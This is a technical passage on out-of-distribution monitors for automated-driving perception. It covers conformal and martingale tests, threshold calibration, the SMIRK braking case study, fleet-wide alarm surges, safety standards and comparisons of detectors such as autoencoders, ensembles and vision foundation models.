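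Waiting doesn't help if each frame looks normal on its own. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a camera that keeps repeating one image. Detectors that score frames separately performed poorly on this fault. *CODiT* instead scores a window of frames. It changes their order or speed, for example by playing them backwards, and a network has to identify the change. Large errors suggest that the original sequence was unusual.

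Kaur and colleagues calculate a conformal p-value for each of several such changes and combine them. They prove a limit on false alarms, assuming that the new window and the calibration windows are independent and that the combined p-values are independent of one another. Since all the p-values come from the same window, an odd but harmless scene could lower them together.

### Martingale tests

A martingale test combines p-values into a number that behaves like a gambler's capital. The capital starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by a factor such as:

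$$\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}, \qquad \text{or}\quad \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}\quad\text{for } \varepsilon = 0.5$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.81 multiplies it by about 0.56. Three frames with p-values of 0.01 raise the capital from 1 to 125. On exchangeable data, the capital is multiplied by 1 on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the car drives. This assumes that the monitor ranks each frame among all earlier ones, which makes the p-values independent.

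P-values computed from the same calibration set are not fully independent, because an unlucky set affects all of them. Bates and colleagues show that with Fisher's method, another way of combining p-values, a nominal false alarm probability of 5% becomes 20.5% when there are three times as many test points as calibration points. At 30 Hz, a car with 10,000 calibration frames would reach this ratio in about 17 minutes.

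Correlated frames are a bigger problem. If the car passes an unusual but familiar building and each frame has a p-value of 0.05, one second of video multiplies the capital by about 30 billion. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that the capital grows continuously on such data even when they are normal, and suggests using only a short sliding window. With a ten-frame window, the building would still raise the capital from 1 to 3,125. The window limits the growth, but an alarm level of 100 no longer guarantees a 1% false alarm probability, so developers have to tune the level on recordings.

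Long normal drives cause the opposite problem by delaying later alarms. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, uniform p-values reduce the logarithm of the capital by about 0.19 per frame on average. After an hour, the capital is so small that consecutive frames with p-values of 0.01 would take more than seven minutes to raise an alarm. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the delay of the standard test can grow in proportion to the time before the change. The paper's remedy is to start a new bet at every frame and combine the bets, so that later bets do not carry earlier losses. In one simulation, this method detected the change up to about 350 times faster.

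Their method can limit either the probability of ever raising a false alarm or how often false alarms occur. The second aim suits a car better, since a car may drive for years. The developer sets a minimum average number of frames before a false alarm, $\gamma$, and the delay in frames is approximately:

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how strongly the data change. In the simulation by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the mean of normally distributed data shifts by 1.2 standard deviations, which gives a divergence of 0.72. At 30 Hz and one false alarm an hour, the formula gives a delay of about 16 frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.5 metres. At one false alarm every 100 hours, the delay is about 22 frames, or 10 metres, so making false alarms 100 times rarer would add less than three metres.

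The formula holds for large $\gamma$ and independent observations. If the monitor used only frames half a second apart, 16 of them would take eight seconds, and the car would travel more than 110 metres. Discarding the frames in between wastes information, so a better method for correlated data might need less time.

### Combining the three scores

If each of Volkswagen's three monitors has a false alarm rate of 1%, the overall rate depends on how many monitors must flag the data and how often their false alarms coincide.

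| Alarm condition | Rate with independent errors | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one score above its threshold | 2.97% | 3% |
| At least two scores above their thresholds | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| All three scores above their thresholds | 0.0001% | 1% |

If one score is enough to flag a frame, the monitors could flag up to 3,240 familiar frames an hour. Setting each threshold to flag 0.33% of familiar frames keeps the total at or below 1%. Developers could also divide the 1% unequally, for example by allowing 0.8% for the input discriminator and 0.1% for each output discriminator if the outputs rarely reveal anything new.

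The two output discriminators score the same list, so their errors probably overlap, and dividing the allowance would make the thresholds stricter than necessary. Developers could instead take the smallest of the three p-values for each frame as a combined score and use another set of familiar recordings to choose one threshold for it. This accounts for the overlap.

Requiring all three flags would sharply reduce false alarms but would miss a deer that the module lists as an ordinary car. The best rule for detecting unfamiliar input therefore differs from the best rule for confirming that such input has disturbed the output.

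### Seasons, regions and new cameras

A threshold can become wrong when driving conditions change, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose 0.5% of summer frames and 5% of winter frames score above the threshold. If the calibration set contains nine summer frames for every winter frame, the false alarm rate is about 1%. In winter it rises to 5%, or 5,400 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second.

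Separate thresholds for summer and winter would bring both rates to 1%, and developers could set them for regions and camera models too. A new camera may need its own threshold because noise, colour and brightness can affect a discriminator's score. Retraining a discriminator also changes its scores, so developers have to recalibrate the threshold even if they use the same recordings.

Recalibration can hide a problem. If a car regularly updated its threshold from its own recent frames, it could gradually stop flagging images from a dirty lens. The false alarm rate would look acceptable while the object detector got worse. Developers should recalibrate only for conditions in which they have tested the AI module, and otherwise retrain the module first.

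Martingale tests can help with this decision. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes retraining when the capital passes a set level. In a test on wine quality data, the capital grew fastest for the type of model whose accuracy fell most after the data changed. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a weighted martingale that adapts to mild changes in the input and raises an alarm for harmful ones. The method is also meant to distinguish changes in the correct answers from inputs too extreme to adapt to. Such a method might adjust to an early autumn evening and still report a blizzard. However, road video would again violate the assumption of independent data.

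### Adaptive thresholds that limit missed outliers

A threshold set from familiar data does not control the detection rate. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) cites benchmark results in which detectors trained on CIFAR-10 missed between 32% and 91% of the unfamiliar images. The paper treats familiar data as the positive class, so it calls this share the false positive rate, which is different from the false alarm rate.

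ASAT limits missed outliers with the help of people who label data during operation:

1. People label every input that the monitor flags and a small random share of those it accepts.
2. The system estimates the share of missed outliers. If people check one in ten accepted inputs, each outlier they find there counts as ten.
3. It adds a safety margin that shrinks as labelled outliers accumulate.
4. It chooses the threshold with the fewest false alarms for which the estimate plus the margin stays below the limit, such as 5%.

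*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) adapts only the threshold in this way. ASAT also retrains the scoring function on the outliers people have found. Yamada and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of missed outliers stays below the limit as long as the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar data don't change. If the unfamiliar data change, the share can exceed the limit until the system adapts.

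By the formula for the margin, the guarantee requires about 27,000 labelled outliers for a limit of 5%, a confidence of 95% and 100 candidate thresholds. With fewer, no threshold qualifies and the algorithm flags every input. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, collecting that many outliers would take about 2,500 hours of driving at 30 frames per second, and longer in practice, because successive frames of the same object are not independent examples.

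A carmaker could collect these data from a test fleet, have people label the recordings later, and send new thresholds to its cars. The limit would apply to the mix of outliers the fleet encountered. If that mix contained thousands of foggy frames and a handful of kangaroos, the monitor could miss every kangaroo and still stay below 5%.

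## What the driving function does with a flag

Volkswagen does not specify how the car should react to a flag. The car could save the frame, stop, or do something in between, and a monitor that is accurate enough for one reaction may be far too unreliable for another. The times and rates below are rough estimates for a car in ordinary traffic, not values from a standard.

| Reaction | When the flag has to arrive | Location in the image | Tolerable false alarms per car | Cost of a false alarm |
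|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the frame for retraining | Within seconds | Useful for labelling | Dozens an hour | Storage and labelling work |
| Lower the module's weight in sensor fusion | Within about 0.1 s | Needed to single out one object | Several an hour | Less accurate positions |
| Slow down | Within seconds for fog, tenths of a second for an object | Needed for an object | One every few hours | Lost time, and a risk from behind if the car brakes hard |
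| Switch to a second channel | Within about 0.1 s | Not needed if the channel replaces the whole output | One every few hours | Jerky or overcautious driving |
| Ask the driver to take over | About 10 s before the danger | Useful if the car displays it | One in tens of hours | Drivers learn to ignore the request |
| Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre | Early enough to reach a safe place | Needed if an object blocks the way | One in thousands of hours | A stationary car in traffic |

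Sensor fusion often weights each sensor's estimate by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the camera puts an obstacle at 40 metres and the radar puts it at 46, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The combined estimate is 43 metres. If a flag raises the camera's assumed standard deviation to 6 metres, its weight falls from 50% to 10% and the estimate becomes 45.4 metres. This helps if the radar is right, but if the flag was a false alarm and the camera is right, the error grows from 3 metres to 5.4. Reweighting also can't restore an object the module missed, so the fusion stage would have to stop treating an empty object list as evidence of a clear road.

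A second channel helps only if it does not share the first one's weakness. Two networks that use the same camera may both fail in fog. The car also needs a rule for switching back, because a score that hovers around the threshold could otherwise make the car alternate between channels several times a second. For example, it might switch to the second channel at 0.60 and return only after the score has stayed below 0.45 for five seconds.

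Asking the driver to take over takes longer. If the driver has ten seconds to respond, the car covers about 140 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h, so a handover suits thickening fog but not a deer 60 metres ahead. GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle regulations, lists a proposal that would require an automated car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition when too little time remains for a handover.

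Of the possible responses to a flag, a minimal risk manoeuvre requires the lowest false alarm rate. Even with one false alarm per 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars that each drive ten hours a day would have one needless stop a day on average. The car must also perceive its surroundings well enough to stop safely, so the flag should identify which sensor or module has become unreliable.

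### SMIRK, where a flag prevents braking

An OOD flag can also stop a car from reacting. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that rejects detections on unfamiliar input. It runs only in a simulator and assists a human driver.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, and the driver has no chance to counteract this. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, gives rear-end collisions as the risk of needless braking.

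The system works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates the time to collision from the current movements of the car and the object.
2. If less than four seconds remain, the object detector YOLOv5 checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around the detection. SMIRK rejects the detection if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004.
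4. A set of rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible. Pedestrians do not fly, for instance.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes with full force.

SMIRK uses an autoencoder rather than a GAN with a discriminator, so its results are weak evidence of how well Volkswagen's scores would work. They are more useful for showing what happens when a flag controls the brakes.

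Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for nightfall and heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and another object. They then tried three ways of cropping the image around the detection and got the best results by stretching each crop to the average proportions of a pedestrian.

The check was unreliable at close range, probably because few training images showed pedestrians nearby, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object in all later images.

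The simulation showed a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Cubes, cones and similar shapes served as unfamiliar objects. The developers used one set of images for internal tests, and a separate team verified the system on another set with different figures. These results are for distances up to 80 metres.

| Measure | Internal test, without check | Internal test, with check | Verification, without check | Verification, with check |
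|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
| Images with a missed pedestrian | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check worked as Borg and colleagues intended, rejecting every cube, cone and other shape that the object detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. Without it, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit of one false detection per 1,000 images. Most of the remaining false detections were of real pedestrians whose bounding boxes did not fit closely enough, so braking for them would have been correct.

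In the verification data, however, the check caused 2,762 more missed pedestrians. About 92% of these misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The object detector alone had missed him in 54 of roughly 67,600 images, and the check raised this to 2,600. The autoencoder had trained on two men and a woman in other clothes, so his work clothes were presumably unfamiliar to it. Guérin and colleagues criticised OOD detectors for this kind of error.

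All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where there is less time to brake. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK still met its requirements, but it is doubtful whether it met one of them. That requirement, as written, allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets only the 3% limit.

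In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with other shapes. The tests included too few scenarios to show how often a rejection would prevent necessary braking.

### Braking from 70 km/h

If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h needs 23.6 metres to stop once the brakes act. A pedestrian standing in the road triggers SMIRK's four-second limit at 78 metres, which leaves about 2.8 seconds to decide before the car must brake. At ten images a second, the system could compare more than 25 images in that time.

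Now suppose someone steps into the road 30 metres ahead. The car has a third of a second.

| Delay before the brakes act | Distance covered during the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 2.9 m | Stops 3.5 m before the pedestrian |
| 0.5 s | 9.7 m | Hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h |
| 1 s | 19.4 m | Hits the pedestrian at 52 km/h |

The first delay is about the time SMIRK would need to wait for the next image and process it, since the longest processing time in the tests was 52 milliseconds. Waiting for five images to confirm a flag would already cause a collision.

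If the car had already slowed to 50 km/h, for example because a monitor had flagged fog, its braking distance would be only 12.1 metres. It could take one second to react and still stop 4 metres before the pedestrian. The lower speed adds about 21 seconds to each kilometre. A monitor can therefore take several seconds to flag a gradual change and still be useful, but it has to flag the pedestrian almost at once.

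One of SMIRK's two collisions shows that detection time is not the only delay. A pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second, although half a second of braking at the assumed rate would have reduced its speed by 4 metres per second. Borg and colleagues recorded no delay between the radar warning and the braking command, so the delay probably occurred before the warning or in the simulated brakes.

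### When the same flag calls for more caution

SMIRK can respond to a flag by doing nothing because a driver is watching the road. It is also designed for a car with other assistance systems, including one for large animals. If its object detector wrongly classifies a deer as a pedestrian, rejecting the detection leaves the driver and those systems to handle the deer.

A driverless car has no such driver, so if it discarded the deer because the image was unfamiliar, it might continue towards a real obstacle. In SMIRK the flag casts doubt on a decision to brake, whereas here it can cast doubt on a decision to keep going. The car should keep tracking the object, stop relying on its label, and plan for it to move in any direction.

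Volkswagen's parking assistant is an easier case. At walking pace, about 1 metre per second, even gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared stops the car within 13 centimetres. Stopping for every flag would be annoying but rarely dangerous. It would also help with the shopping trolley that the module fails to list, if the input discriminator flags the frame.

The driving function may need to react differently to different flags from a road-sign detector. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a detector that can reject images because of poor light, noise or camera damage, which could trigger a safe state in the wider driving system. But Hawkins warns that a falsely detected stop sign can make the car stop unexpectedly and cause a rear-end collision. Ignoring a doubtful sign in one frame may therefore be safer than braking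 for it.

The driving function can usually discard a few flagged frames because the detector has other chances to find the same object. Hawkins requires the detector to find stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car records about 170 frames over that distance. If the camera is damaged, all of them may be useless, and the car needs another source of information or has to slow down.

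### Production cars with two driving stacks

Some production cars, such as the Mercedes-Benz CLA, already have a second channel. The CLA uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which NVIDIA describes as a combination of an end-to-end AI stack and a safety-certified classical stack for perception and planning. Each stack is a full set of software that turns sensor data into driving decisions. NVIDIA says the classical stack runs in parallel and provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

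The classical stack gives a car a system to switch to when its learned stack becomes unreliable, but this does not show that an OOD flag triggers the switch. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the full system. Such an evaluator could work without measuring unfamiliarity, for example by rejecting a planned path that passes through an object detected by the classical stack.

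The two approaches would catch different errors. A check of the planned path could stop the car from driving into a deer that the classical stack has detected, even if the OOD monitor did not flag the image. The monitor might still help if both stacks missed the deer.

### Many robotaxis asking for help at once

Driverless taxis can't hand over to a driver, but they can ask remote staff for help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of them did so at the same time.

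Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars handled the outage, which affected nearly a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm the decision. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

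Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported a local fleet of about 1,000 vehicles and warned that stationary robotaxis could block emergency services in a disaster. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, which a car needs to reach remote staff. At a later city hearing, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, recorded that the surge had also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders.

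The documented trigger was a dark traffic light, which the cars had rules for, and Waymo does not mention an OOD detector in its account. The event is still relevant to OOD monitors because fog, snow or a faulty software update could likewise make them raise flags across a whole fleet at once.

Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour at random times, the workers can keep up on average. If all the cars ask within the same ten minutes, 800 are still waiting at the end, and the last gets an answer 40 minutes later. Developers can't predict this backlog from a single car's false alarm rate. They would also have to test how many cars flag the same event and give each car a safe way to wait.

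Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. The equivalent for an OOD monitor would be to tell the car when a flag has a known cause. This is reasonable only if developers have shown that the driving function can handle that cause, since a blizzard can blind a camera even when it has been identified as the cause of the flag.

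### Flagged frames as training data

Developers can use recorded frames to improve later versions of the AI module. Each recording should include a few seconds before and after the flag, since the best view of an object may come later. Limiting the frames kept from each event prevents frames from one long tunnel from filling the dataset.

A collection of only flagged frames would be biased. If the module classifies a deer as a car and all three of Volkswagen's scores stay low, the vehicle records nothing. Developers therefore also need a random sample of unflagged frames. Similarly, in ASAT, people also label some of the inputs that the monitor accepts.

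Someone then has to label the frames correctly. In SMIRK's training data, anything that is not a pedestrian automatically counts as a negative example. An object detector trained this way on a frame with an unlabelled deer would learn to treat the deer as background, so retraining would make the problem worse. Developers need to add a class for deer, or at least one for unknown obstacles.

Retraining the monitor too early can hide a danger, just as recalibrating its threshold can. If developers add frames that show deer to the input discriminator's training data before the AI module can handle deer, the monitor may stop flagging such frames.

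### What the standards and UN rules require

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed component. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, for example because perception is inadequate.

According to Borg and colleagues, the SOTIF process requires developers to analyse risks, test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the function. None of these steps requires an OOD detector. A developer could add one to reduce a risk, or restrict the car to conditions where it does not need one.

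The ISO specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448:2022 to AI systems. Its clause on operation has headings for technical safety measures, field data collection, risk evaluation and retraining, but none for OOD detection. According to the introduction, AI has too many uses for detailed requirements to be possible. Developers instead have to argue that their particular system is safe.

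Other organisations connect the specification more directly with unfamiliar data. UL Solutions, a safety certification company, illustrates the specification with an animal class missing from the training data. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes a safety process that combines the three ISO documents and includes OOD detection during operation, although its example is a motor controller. All About Industries, a trade publication, says that clause 14 requires continuous safety monitoring and mentions anomaly detection as part of it.

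ISO also applies its guidance to AI used as a safety mechanism. If a carmaker relied on a GAN discriminator to trigger braking or a handover, the discriminator would need its own safety requirements and evidence. A discriminator that only selects frames for retraining would be easier to justify, because a missed frame has no immediate effect on the car.

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both published, but an ISO document is not in itself a law. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It would have legal force in the countries that apply it. The regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and to operate a safety management system.

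Draft Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the draft's annex tables with wording about fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs also lists a parallel proposal for a global technical regulation, which calls for virtual, track and road tests, and for monitoring and reporting after vehicles enter service.

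These requirements concern safety results and company processes, not a particular kind of detector. Monitoring vehicles in service is also different from scoring camera frames. A manufacturer could collect reports of crashes and near misses without an OOD monitor in any car. Even if a car flagged every unfamiliar frame, the company might not analyse the flags.

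## Comparison with other detectors on driving data

Neither the standards nor the UN rules require a particular detector, so a carmaker can choose something other than a GAN. The main alternatives are autoencoders, ensembles of networks that perform the same task, diffusion models, and distances in the feature space of large pretrained vision models. None of the whole-image driving experiments below includes a discriminator like Volkswagen's, so the comparison is partly indirect. In the closest direct test, by Kong and Ramanan on Cityscapes, an ordinary GAN discriminator on pixels did worse than the segmentation network's own confidence.

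### Predicting crashes with an autoencoder

SelfOracle, the monitor that sets its threshold with a fitted Gamma curve, is an early autoencoder-based detector. Stocco and Calzana tested it in 2019 on three networks that steer a simulated car along its lane. They ran 72 two-lap simulations. For each combination of network and track, one simulation had normal conditions and seven had altered light or weather.

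SelfOracle had to predict when the car would crash or leave the road. An alarm counted as correct only if it came during a window of about three seconds, which ended more than four seconds before the event. At the simulator's top speed of 48 km/h, the car covers over 50 metres in those four seconds.

The 5% and 1% settings below are target false alarm rates for normal driving. The last column gives the measured rate in altered conditions.

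| Detector | AUROC | Events predicted, 5% setting | Events predicted, 1% setting | False alarms, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 55.9% | 11.9% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 59.7% | 10.6% |
| Recurrent network that predicts the next frame | 0.915 | 9.8% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 20.9% | 9.7% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the rate at the setting that produced the 77% was 4.6%. In altered conditions, the variational autoencoder raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, so fewer than three in ten alarms preceded a crash or a departure from the road.

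The simplest autoencoder did about as well as the variational one, which suggests that this kind of monitor is easy to build. The recurrent network had almost the same AUROC but missed nine in ten events. It ranked the windows well, so the fitted threshold was probably too high for its scores. A monitor with a good AUROC can therefore still fail at the threshold its developers choose.

SelfOracle predicted events nearly as well six seconds ahead as shortly before they happened. Stocco and Calzana warn that this may be because the light and weather worsened gradually in their simulations. Sudden hazards, such as a deer running into the road, lack this gradual build-up.

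DeepRoad, the weakest detector by AUROC, uses a GAN in its testing method, but its input check contains no discriminator. The check takes features from VGG19, a pretrained image classifier, compresses them to three numbers and measures the distance to the nearest training images. Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version because the original code was not available. DeepRoad's poor result is no evidence against GAN discriminators and only weak evidence against pretrained features, because three numbers can hold very little of what VGG19 extracts from a street scene.

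### Networks that disagree

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests a different kind of monitor, the deep ensemble, in the same simulator. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the driving network, each trained from different random starting weights. All copies process each frame, and the variance of their outputs is the distance score.

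Suppose five copies output steering angles of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 degrees on a familiar road, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 degrees. In heavy snow, the same copies might output −3, 2, 5, 9 and 12 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 5.3 degrees. The average is still a plausible 5 degrees, so the problem is visible only in the spread of the outputs.

Grewal and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with different neurons switched off. The method needs only one set of weights, but the researchers had to add dropout layers throughout the network. The test data covered more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures.

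The two methods detected 6–15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, a monitor that uses maps of where the network directs its attention. The ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few copies. The best method reached an F3-score of 94%. This measure combines precision $P$ and detection rate $R$ but gives far more weight to detection:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9P+R}$$

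A monitor can reach an F3-score of 94% by detecting about 93% of failures with no false alarms, or by detecting every failure with 39% of its alarms false. The F3-score alone would therefore not show whether a monitor raises few enough false alarms for use in a car.

Some failures in the test came from faults the researchers deliberately introduced into the driving network. An autoencoder that checks only the camera images is unlikely to detect such a fault on an ordinary road, which may explain part of the ensembles' advantage. Two of the three researchers had also worked on SelfOracle, so the comparison is not independent, though they had no obvious reason to make their earlier tool look bad.

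SelfOracle's figures are now mostly of historical interest because ensembles have outperformed it in its own simulator. Ensembles also outperformed a GAN discriminator in the ankle exoskeleton test by Tourk and colleagues, which is the only direct win over a GAN discriminator described here.

Transferring the method to an object detector takes more work because the output is a list of objects that varies in length, not a single number like a steering angle. The monitor would first have to match the objects in one list with those in another. All copies also learn from the same recordings, so they may all classify a deer as a car. The variance would then be low, and the monitor would not flag the mistake.

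### Large pretrained vision models

A newer approach takes features from a network that somebody else has already trained on a huge and varied collection of images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared four families of such models. Among them are CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects that a user describes in words. The monitor uses only the part that encodes images:

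1. The encoder turns each training image of the AI module into a feature vector, usually with 500 to 1,500 numbers.
2. A second, much simpler model learns how these vectors are distributed.
3. In operation, the monitor encodes the new frame and flags it if its features have a low density under this model.

The encoder's weights stay fixed, and the monitor needs no access to the AI module. Keser and colleagues tried five models for the second step, from average cosine similarity to a normalizing flow, which gave the best results with Grounding DINO. A flow is an invertible network $g$ that maps the training features to a standard Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}$. The density of a feature vector $f$ is:

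$$p(f) = \mathcal{N}(g(f))\,\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

The determinant corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around $f$. For example, if a single feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the flow subtracts 10 and halves the result, so the correction is 0.5. The density is then about 0.20 at a value of 10 and about 0.002 at 16.

For long feature vectors, the flow combines many simple layers. Each layer leaves one part of the vector, $x_1$, unchanged and uses it to scale and shift the rest:

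$$y_2 = x_2\,e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1)$$

Two small networks calculate $s$ and $t$. Since $x_1$ is still available afterwards, the layer can be reversed exactly, and its determinant is easy to calculate.

The familiar images in the main test came from Cityscapes. The Lost and Found images show real streets with small obstacles, and the other test sets contained Cityscapes images with artificial objects, fog or rain. The values are AUROCs. GradNorm, nearest neighbour and energy are scores computed from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes.

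| Detector | Lost and Found | Artificial objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO with flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same architecture trained on ImageNet, with flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) with flow | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with flow | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
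| Nearest neighbour | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Broader pretraining helped most with new objects. For weather, an ordinary ImageNet classifier could do just as well, and the ImageNet ResNet-50 beat the CLIP ResNet-50 on both fog and rain. Keser and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Cityscapes and measured the density of the autoencoders' codes. The best AUROC was 0.77 on Lost and Found and 0.63 on artificial rain. These results don't test SelfOracle's method, which uses reconstruction error, because Keser and colleagues did not measure it.

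The choice of density model matters as much as the encoder. With the larger Grounding DINO encoder, average cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.60 on artificial objects, while the flow reached 0.99. With the largest CLIP encoder, the flow was worse than cosine similarity on Lost and Found (0.88 against 0.94). One of the 95 possible combinations of 19 encoders and five density models stands out, but it was identified by its results on the test outliers. Its scores are therefore probably somewhat optimistic, although it did well on several different datasets.

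Image differences other than the objects themselves may also explain some of the success with objects. Lost and Found shows different streets from Cityscapes, and the image generator that inserted the artificial objects could have left traces that the encoder picks up. A control set of the same Lost and Found streets without obstacles would show how much the obstacles contribute.

The method appears to need no outliers, but the encoder's training pictures probably include many of the objects that a carmaker's recordings lack. This is a practical advantage because nobody has to collect photographs of those objects, such as deer. Keser and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but they use a few unfamiliar images to set the threshold. A carmaker could instead set it at a percentile of the scores for familiar images.

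### From Indian streets to light fog

The results for one monitor, the larger Grounding DINO encoder with a flow, depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar images. In every row, the threshold falsely flags 5% of the familiar images. For real weather, the familiar images are clear-weather pictures from the same dataset, ACDC. In all other rows they come from Cityscapes.

| Unfamiliar images | Detection rate |
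|---|---|
| Indian streets | 100% |
| Dense artificial fog | 100% |
| Real night | 98% |
| Artificial objects | 98% |
| Real snow | 96% |
| Real fog | 92% |
| Small obstacles (Lost and Found) | 84% |
| Real rain | 65% |
| Light artificial fog | 64% |

The two kinds of artificial fog give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in density. The monitor detected 100% of the images with denser fog and 64% of those with thinner fog, while the largest CLIP encoder with a flow detected 79% and 33%. The monitor also detected nearly all images with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed a third of the real rain images, which have no drops on the lens.

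Failing to detect light fog is harmless if the AI module still works in it, so Keser and colleagues also tested whether the score is related to errors. They ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on the Indian images and kept only the images that the monitor rated most familiar. For the network with a ResNet-50 backbone, the mean IoU rose from 43.6% for all images to 49.4% for the most familiar quarter. Löhdefink and colleagues (2020), including the Volkswagen inventor Peter Schlicht, had earlier tried to connect unfamiliarity with errors by linking a loss of performance to the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance).

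The ranking is useful, but at the threshold in the table, the monitor flags practically every Indian image, including the quarter on which the segmentation network did best. A car with this threshold would raise an alarm almost continuously in India.

### Diffusion models and the choice of scale

A diffusion model can also estimate how common a feature vector is. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained one on features from ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The model learns to predict the noise in a noisy feature vector. To score a new vector, the monitor follows a path from it to pure Gaussian noise, computes the density at the end and corrects for the stretching along the way, much as a flow does.

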